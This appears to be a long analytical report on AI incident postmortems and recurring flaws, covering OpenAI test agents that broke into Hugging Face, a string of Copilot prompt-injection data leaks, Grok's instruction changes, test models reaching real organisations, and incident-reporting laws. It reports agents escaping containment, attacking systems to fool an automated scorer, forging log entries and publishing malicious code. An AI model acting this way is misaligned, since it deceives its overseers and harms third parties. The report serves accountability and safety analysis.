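Outsiders saw the damage before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems. Its investigators found some Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on OpenAI's list while responding to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the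 incident on 21 July.

Hugging Face published a technical postmortem on 29 July, and OpenAI published its own on 26 August. This gave readers a rare chance to compare accounts from two companies with different interests. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text. OpenAI's report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents.

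OpenAI nevertheless disclosed a great deal. Its report ends with a table of more than 60 events, starting on 20 April and mostly timed to the minute. The causes it gives include tasks that may have been impossible, models trained to be very persistent, and training that had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

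The report gives less detail about what people decided. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using a shared software store as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to the software store. It rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

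OpenAI describes the decisions of 27 June and 7 July in its main text but leaves both out of its table of events. It doesn't say who approved the restart or what evidence they had that the repair was sufficient. It concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the same facts more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

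In a blameless review, investigators would ask what rule the on-call staff were following on 27 June. The staff may not have had one, since in August OpenAI was still drafting its criteria for escalating this kind of behaviour. If so, the cause was a missing rule, and writing it was the job of someone more senior. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signals, so it may yet publish an answer. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies gaps in monitoring and governance, and reports that broader questions about standards and controls remain unanswered.

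### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

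Unlike OpenAI's, their report gives the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. The agents expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check.

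The right repair depends on the agents' motive. If they had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that try to deceive whatever checks them are a bigger problem for OpenAI's plan, which depends heavily on monitoring what agents write and do. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had tried to trick the scorer, but treated this as a smaller part of the incident.

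The two reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found forged entries, all of them small experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors used different logs from the ones it gave the reviewers, but neither report establishes whether they did.

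Perhaps the most useful part of the review is its account of how the reviewers discovered that their data was incomplete. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After their second visit, the reviewers reported that they had taken 100 random messages from the agents' message board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the author in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

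OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers already had some of them. After another check, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity. Without the board as a second source, they might never have known how much was missing. Reviewers of other incidents could use the same method, for instance by checking a company's list of affected customers against its server logs.

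### What the reviewers could not check

OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The reviewers therefore didn't examine the training in May, when agents first used such message boards, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. The decision of 27 June, which mattered most, fell within the dates but outside the seven questions they had agreed to answer, so no independent party has published a review of it.

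In July, METR had called for something much broader. According to The Decoder, its proposal included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

The reviewers couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues admit that they couldn't rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was studying, so their report may make the agents look better than they were.

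OpenAI could also remove any information from the review that wasn't already public, apart from the review's general scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future. They stand by their conclusions, and disclosing these pressures helps readers decide how far to trust the report.

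### Whether OpenAI's promises can be checked

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. It introduces many of the measures with the words "Changes made", but several of these are tools that OpenAI "is developing" or rules that it "will" write. None has a named owner or a completion date.

Some of the measures set time targets. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI could publish its response times each quarter so that outsiders could compare them with that figure.

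OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Replaying an incident is a sensible test, but outsiders can't repeat it. As with the email company's filter, catching the known case is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch variants.

OpenAI had completed some emergency measures before it published the report. It says it blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July. A flaw the agents found in the software store has a CVE identifier, which outsiders can look up. Outsiders have no comparable record for the longer-term plan, and OpenAI's later containment failures suggest the plan was at best unfinished.

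### The three cases scored

The table scores each company's published account. The sycophancy update entry combines OpenAI's two posts, and the Hugging Face entry covers only OpenAI's own report.

| Part of a postmortem | Sycophancy update | Claude quality bugs | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated timeline | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but its table omits two key decisions |
| People affected | Barely, with no count | Mostly, as shares of requests and users | Mostly, with one affected organisation unnamed |
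| Causes | Yes, without measurements | Yes | Mostly, but not why the tests continued |
| Why checks missed it | Yes, including the overruled testers | Yes | Partly |
| Owner for each action | No | No | No |
| Date for each action | No | No | No |
| Test for each action | No | No | For a few |

All three accounts explain the past far better than they commit the company to future action. One reason is that a company can finish explaining the past before it publishes, while missing a published deadline can embarrass it months later. A short follow-up after 90 days, listing each action as finished, late or abandoned, would fill most of the gaps in the last three rows.

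### Microsoft's slow correction

A company can also publish an explanation that turns out to be wrong. In 2023 attackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge valid logins and read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The attack affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

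In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, which describes how Microsoft took six months to correct a public explanation. In a blog post on 6 September 2023, Microsoft said that the key used in the intrusion had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails so that engineers can study the failure. Microsoft later found no crash dump that contained the key. It admitted to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to correct it.

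The error was forgivable, since investigators often have to revise an early theory. The delay in correcting it is harder to defend because customers were relying on the post to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the key.

OpenAI handled its revisions better after the Hugging Face breach. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several changes to the company's public account, including a later report that agents had used four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections preserve a record of what a company knew and when, which silent changes destroy. OpenAI also clarified that Astra, its next model, hadn't been involved. Its August report supports this but adds that a different model from the same family had regained administrator access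 to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The clarification alone might therefore have reassured readers too much.

The Board also compared Microsoft's handling of keys with other cloud providers' practices, blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority, and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". Companies rarely examine themselves this way. The Board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for reform with specific timelines. Such a plan tells outsiders who is responsible for the reforms and when they are due, and all three AI companies' accounts lack both details. However, the Board couldn't compel Microsoft to give evidence and depended on its cooperation.

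### Reasons for publishing less

Lawyers often advise against publishing a detailed postmortem because people harmed can quote it in court. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers, partly because this can keep the findings out of a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed that it had hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

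Legal risk justifies careful wording about causes more than it justifies leaving out corrective actions. US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, so a promise to add an approval step by September carries less risk than an explanation of why it was missing. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about accidents out of civil suits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. If lawmakers gave AI postmortems similar protection, companies would probably be more candid, but the law would still have to let victims get the facts they need for a claim.

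Attackers can learn from a postmortem too, but a company can publish the dates and effects at once and withhold the method until the repairs are in place, as it can with an advisory. OpenAI waited five weeks after its first announcement to describe the agents' methods at length, and meanwhile worked on patches with the maker of the software store.

Privacy matters most when the evidence consists of people's conversations. OpenAI couldn't publish the chats in which GPT-4o had encouraged someone's delusion without exposing that person. It could have sorted a sample of conversations by type of harm and published the counts, with invented examples. The email company could tell the public that 14 customers had lost payroll or medical files, and tell each customer which of their files were lost.

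Some companies also withhold details as trade secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed figures from the METR and Redwood review, such as the budgets it had given the agents. Readers can't judge whether a missing figure mattered, but an outsider who has seen the full text can. Any company could easily include a statement about redactions like the one from these reviewers, provided the reviewer it chooses doesn't depend on the company for money or future access.

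## Why fixed flaws come back

A company can publish a good postmortem, complete every action it listed and still have the same kind of failure a few months later. Suppose the email company releases its approval step at the end of September, and in December a stranger's message again gets a private file out of the assistant. Customers see the same leak, but it could have any of four causes, each needing a different remedy.

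### Four ways a flaw returns

The repair may have covered only the reported example. For instance, the approval step may apply only to attachments, while the new message makes the assistant paste the file's text into its reply. Ordinary software has many cases like this. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, describes flaws in Windows and in the code behind the Chrome browser whose first patches blocked only the route the original attack had taken. Attackers then reached the same underlying fault by another route.

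A fixed flaw may come back because a later update undid a good repair. Stone (2022) traces one such flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. WebKit's developers fixed it completely in 2013, reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed it again in January 2022 because attackers were using it. AI companies run the same risk whenever they retrain a model.

Another team may have repeated the flawed design. For example, the email company might also sell a calendar assistant, built by a different group, that attaches files without asking. Sometimes a fix exists but doesn't reach every product that needs it. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, reported that the maker of a graphics chip had fixed several flaws in its software, but phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo, as well as Google's own Pixel phones, still lacked the fixes.

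Finally, staff may not have followed a process the company promised. After the August leak, the email company might have promised to run its old tests before every release, only for a hurried engineer to skip them in November.

By 15 June 2022, Project Zero's Stone had counted 18 flaws that attackers exploited that year before a patch existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. For the whole year, 17 of 41 were variants, or 41%, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

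The 41 flaws are only those that attackers used and somebody noticed. Most patched flaws never appear in such a list, so the figures don't show that 41% of patches fail. Defenders may also notice variants more easily because they know what to look for. The figures do show that attackers often exploit incomplete repairs. Stone thought better patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the first 18. She also wanted vendors to show a planned repair early to the person who found the flaw. If the email company had done that, the researcher might have asked what would happen when the assistant pasted a file's text into a reply.

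### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The cause of a recurring flaw is often easier to identify than to remove, because removing it can mean changing how the company works. The distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning in Argyris's *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) helps explain this. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error without questioning the rule it was following, as a thermostat turns on the heat to keep a room at 68°F. In double-loop learning, the organisation also questions the rule, as a thermostat would if it could check whether 68°F was the right temperature.

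The table applies the distinction to the email company.

| Cause | Single-loop response | Double-loop question |
|---|---|---|
| The repair covered only the reported example | Extend the repair to the new example | Why do we close a report as soon as the original message stops working? |
| A later update undid the repair | Restore the repair | Why could anyone release an update without running the old tests? |
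| Another team repeated the design | Repair the second product | Why does each team write its own rules for access to files? |
| Staff didn't follow a promised process | Remind staff of the process | What made skipping it look sensible? |

Argyris argued that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. Errors are easy to correct when nobody gets into trouble and nobody has to re-examine a goal. Answering the questions in the last column can get someone into trouble and force people to re-examine a goal, for example if a manager set an impossible release date.

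He also thought senior managers get the wrong information for this kind of learning. They need figures they can compare across departments, so they see results but not how those results came about. A security director may learn that her team closed 48 of 50 reports this year without learning that nine of those 48 reports described the same leak. The engineers know, but they may not tell her if they expect blame.

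New tools don't necessarily help. Argyris worked with the managers of a large newspaper who blamed their rivalries on poor financial information and bought a better system. A year later, some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. An AI company that responds to every failure with another monitoring tool could also end up with its harder problems hidden inside its tools.

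He and a colleague studied organisations decades ago, so his evidence can't show that AI companies behave this way. Single-loop learning is the right response to most flaws, because a company that reconsidered its whole design after each report would repair very little. It might be sensible to reconsider the design when a second flaw has the same root cause as an earlier one, provided that somebody is checking for shared causes.

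### Six data leaks through Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has had plenty of chances to check. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it handled at least six reports of prompt injections that could make a Copilot assistant leak a user's data:

- EchoLeak: an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, send out data without a click from the user. The security firm Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.
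- Adam Logue's leak: a spreadsheet with hidden instructions could do much the same when a user asked for a summary and then clicked once. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* dates his report to 15 August 2025 and the fix to 26 September.
- Reprompt: a link could carry instructions to the consumer version of Copilot. The security firm Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).
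- CVE-2026-24299: Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that a shared document could make Copilot leak a user's email. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog, he dates his report to 16 October 2025 and the fix to 5 March 2026.
- CoSnitch: another link attacked the consumer version. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*.
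- SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824): a link could make the enterprise search tool give up emails and login codes. Microsoft assigned the identifier on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical, as The Next Web reported.

Whether the six cases share a root cause depends on how broadly we define it. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks that people had already found in a dozen products. Such leaks become possible when an assistant can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. All six meet these conditions. Rehberger traces the pattern back to a leak in Bing Chat that he reported in 2023, and he credits Microsoft as the first vendor to acknowledge and address it.

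On a narrower definition, the six differ in how the attacker's text got in and how the data got out, but Reprompt and SearchLeak had the same way in. In January, Varonis wrote in *Reprompt* (2026) that enterprise customers were not affected. Five months later, Taler wrote in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the team was surprised to find the same technique working in the enterprise search tool, which supposedly had extra safeguards.

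The January statement may well have been true, because Reprompt needed several weaknesses at once and the enterprise product may have lacked one. But "not affected" refers to the complete attack, and other products could still share the risky part of the design. SearchLeak looks like an example of the third cause, another product repeating a design. Rehberger mentions more than 80 products called Copilot and found that their protections varied with the site that hosted them.

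CoSnitch is harder to excuse because Microsoft already had Varonis's report of it when it patched Reprompt in January. Both leaks affected the same consumer product and began with a link, and Microsoft took about eight months to release the fixes for CoSnitch.

Microsoft's best defence is that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely. It had also used more than one barrier. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack that got past several in turn, including a detector for injected instructions. Rehberger agrees that injection has no certain fix, and concludes that vendors should restrict how data can leave the system. Google and OpenAI have adopted a partial fix of this kind for the whole class of flaw. Their assistants open a web address on their own initiative only if a search index shows that it is public. An address that someone has just built out of stolen data won't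 be in the index. Rehberger doesn't think Copilot does this yet, and warns that the method limits large thefts without preventing small ones.

### Grok's three failures in 2025

The Copilot leaks came mostly from design flaws. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the problem was poor control over changes to its chatbot, Grok. The table lists each promise and what happened next, based on statements that xAI and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin posted on X.

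| Failure | xAI's explanation | Promised control | Next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee had changed the instructions without asking anyone | None beyond reversing the change | In May somebody again changed the instructions without approval |
| 14 May: Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Somebody had got around the review process | Checks to stop employees changing instructions without review, public instructions, and a monitoring team on duty at all hours | In July an update to other code changed Grok's instructions |
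| 8 July: Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler | The update had brought back old instructions | Deletion of those instructions, more monitoring and new checks before release | |

In February Babuschkin treated the problem as one employee's mistake. xAI corrected the instructions but left in place whatever had allowed one person to change them, which is single-loop learning. By May the company had a review process, by its own account, but somebody got around it. This is an example of the fourth cause, staff not following a process.

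The May promises were better, and outsiders could check one of them because xAI did publish Grok's instructions. In early July, anyone could read a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed the line on 8 July but later blamed a different set of instructions, which had entered through separate code. The promise to publish and review the main instructions didn't necessarily cover the ones xAI blamed.

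xAI's promise of constant monitoring also looks doubtful. By the company's account, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the faulty version ran for 16 hours. Perhaps the monitoring team didn't exist yet, missed the posts overnight, or lacked the authority to switch Grok off. Outsiders could have told which if xAI had published who was on duty and what they were allowed to do.

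After the July incident, xAI tested its repair on the posts that had triggered Grok's bad responses. That is a reasonable first test, but it covers only the reported examples and would not reveal forgotten instructions elsewhere in the code.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 the same flaw affected several companies because they used the same supplier. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but some had it, and models from four developers attacked real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that these models, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, didn't need an unknown vulnerability to get online.

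| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | July | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |

The dates for the first two developers come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from press reports that Willison quotes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had named Irregular as the tester that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI shared. Google's cases showed that Google was a fourth customer.

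Apparently nobody knew about the problem before late July, so nobody could have warned others. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Automatic alarms were little help, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, because they go off all the time in a hacking test. Testing every route to the internet before the exercises began would have been much easier, and Anthropic admits it would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

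OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July then prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified its three incidents by 24 July. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing, and without OpenAI's disclosure they might still not know that an AI model had broken into their systems.

Private warnings were slower. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the victims on Monday, 27 July. Three days is quick by the standards of vulnerability disclosure, but Irregular's other customers had no warning over that weekend. Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same real website, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Irregular switched off the exercise after working on the problem with one customer. If anyone had spotted the first attack in time,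 the site's owner could have avoided the later ones.

The same weekend, the UK's AI Security Institute ran separate tests, from 25 to 28 July, and deliberately gave its agents internet access. Willison quotes its report of 19 cases of unsanctioned action. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. But Anthropic had learned on 24 July that, in one of Irregular's exercises, the same model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. If Anthropic had alerted everyone testing Mythos 5 that day, the institute might have restricted the agents or watched them live. The alert might also have made no difference, since the institute went ahead with its tests four days after OpenAI's public warning.

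Irregular was best placed to warn everyone, because only it could see the problem across its customers. It published its account only after the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes, and it says the industry needs clearer ways to share such information. Testing contracts could provide one by giving testers the right to tell every customer at once about a fault in the test environment, without naming the customer whose test revealed it.

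The accounts also differ on the cause. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while Meta blames Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular traces the issue to a single exercise, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different exercises. All three had an open internet connection, so repairing only that one exercise would have been a point fix. Irregular says it is also changing its controls on internet access.

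Google knew about its cases in July but confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It said they didn't warrant disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Harm is a poor test here because a harmless incident may warn other developers about a shared cause before it does harm. Irregular says it had closed the hole before 30 July, so an announcement from Google in August would not have stopped more attacks through it, but developers that used other testers could have learned from the announcement.

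### OpenAI's failure of 20 September

OpenAI had another containment failure less than four weeks after it published its August report on the Hugging Face breach. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to control which internet addresses it could look up, then sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

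Three of OpenAI's August commitments apply here. It had promised stronger security around its test and training systems, but an agent still found a way out on 20 September. The other two are 30-minute targets, one for notifying staff and one for either ruling out a serious alert or pausing the activity. OpenAI did stop the run, but outsiders can't tell whether it met either target without the times of the alert and the stop.

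The two escapes used different routes, so they had different root causes if the term is defined narrowly, but more broadly they were the same failure, in which an agent trying to finish a task found an opening in a barrier its developers had trusted. Repairing the filter would be single-loop learning. The wider pause came closer to double-loop learning because it put OpenAI's training schedule in question.

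Willison quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying in October that since a breach involving Medicare the company had added monitoring that allows "immediate intervention" when models reach the internet in ways they shouldn't. It is unclear whether this monitoring is one of the measures OpenAI committed to in August or a new one it added because those had fallen short. Readers could tell if OpenAI had published an owner and a date for each August commitment.

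### A recurrence rate, and why outsiders can't compute it

A company could measure how often its repairs fail to last. The recurrence rate is the share of valid reports that have the same root cause as a report the company had already closed:

recurrence rate = reports sharing a root cause with a closed report ÷ all valid reports

Suppose the email company receives 50 valid reports in a year, not counting duplicates. Three describe rewordings that get past the old filter, two describe a leak that returned after a model update, and one describes the calendar assistant attaching files without asking. The rate is:

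6 ÷ 50 = 12%

Half of the recurrences come from repairs that were too narrow, so the company would do better to spend its money on more varied tests than on coordinating its teams.

The next year the company pays researchers to look for variants. It receives 50 ordinary reports, again with six recurrences, and the paid search adds another 30 valid reports, of which 24 are recurrences. The rate is now:

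(6 + 24) ÷ (50 + 30) = 37.5%

The rate has tripled, but the repairs may be no worse than before, and customers are safer if the company fixes what the researchers found. The company should therefore publish separate rates for ordinary reports and for its own search. The rate also tends to rise as a product ages, because a new product has no closed reports that a new report could match.

A company could also lower the rate without improving anything. It could stop looking for variants, or describe each root cause so narrowly that no two reports match. It could also leave reports open, since a flaw counts as returning only after the company has closed the first report.

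The recurrence rate among the six Copilot leaks depends on how the root cause is defined. If it is an assistant that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, all five leaks after EchoLeak are recurrences, or 83% of the six. If it is a link that carries instructions, the rate is at most 17%, because only SearchLeak can count, and only if Varonis reported it after Microsoft had patched Reprompt. CoSnitch doesn't count under this narrower definition because Varonis reported it while Reprompt was still open. Neither figure is Microsoft's real rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many valid reports it received.

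Outsiders can't calculate how often fixed flaws come back. Companies rarely publish how many valid reports they accept, and when they fix flaws without notice, neither the first report nor the flaw's return leaves a public record. Even a published fix may not show what caused the flaw. Rehberger had reported an earlier Copilot leak in 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* quotes him as unsure how Microsoft had fixed it. He had noticed that his attacks no longer worked and that Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. That suggests Microsoft had blocked one way for data to leak, but it doesn't show whether the company had blocked any others.

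## Legal reporting duties and outside scrutiny

Because companies choose what to publish, outsiders can't work out how often fixed flaws return. Several new laws limit that choice by requiring companies to report some failures to a government body within hours or days, and some of these laws also require them to tell users. But most of these duties apply only after an attack or injury, so a company that learns of a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it can usually still keep it secret.

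### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that let malicious code run in the product or leave it unable to protect important data.

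The manufacturer reports in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, it sends an early warning, which can be very short.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the problem, what it has done and what users can do.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround for a vulnerability, or within a month of the second report for an incident.

According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the reporting deadlines run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the event happened, and it may carry out a quick assessment first. The third stage has a gap, because a manufacturer that never produces a fix or workaround for a vulnerability never owes a final report on it, although the authorities can ask for updates.

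The reports go through a single website to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then forwards each report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The manufacturer must also tell affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is slow, the national team can tell users instead. After a severe incident, the team can also inform the public or order the manufacturer to do so.

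The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

From 11 December 2027 the Act will also regulate how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. They will have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports and repair vulnerabilities "without delay". They must also report vulnerabilities in a component to whoever maintains it. Once a security update is available, they must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. They may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the update.

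This rule would have prohibited a silent fix like Anthropic's repair of the Claude Code sandbox. But a product on the market before 11 December 2027 comes under the new rules only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's guidance, updates don't usually count as substantial if they neither change the product's purpose nor add new risks. AI products gain new abilities so often that many will probably be substantially modified, but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its product has been.

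### Whether the Act covers a hosted chatbot

A chatbot that people use only in a web browser normally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software only if users receive it and run it on their own systems, for instance by installing it.

If the same company also offers a phone app, the app is a product under the Act. The company's servers count as part of that product if the app needs them for one of its functions and the company designed their software or had it designed. A chatbot app generally needs the model on the server to answer questions, so a leak through the server could be reportable because some customers use the app. An identical leak from a rival that has only a website would not be reportable.

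The duty to report may not extend to another company's servers. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose app runs on Amazon's cloud. The insurer must report an incident that affects its app, but not one that affects Amazon's infrastructure or a standard service the app uses. By the same reasoning, if the email assistant sends its text to another developer's standard model, the email company might not have to report a failure inside that model. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers larger cloud providers, but it requires them to report significant incidents, not flaws.

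### Laws written for AI

Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet.

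Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

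California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (the largest, most capable ones) to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

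The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the examples given by the law firm Fisher Phillips, which are loss of control and malicious misuse. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

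The public can't obtain incident reports filed under California's SB 53 through records requests, and legislators and the governor may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state office that receives the reports will publish a yearly summary, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as anonymised and aggregated. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers.

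New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028.

### What the laws leave out

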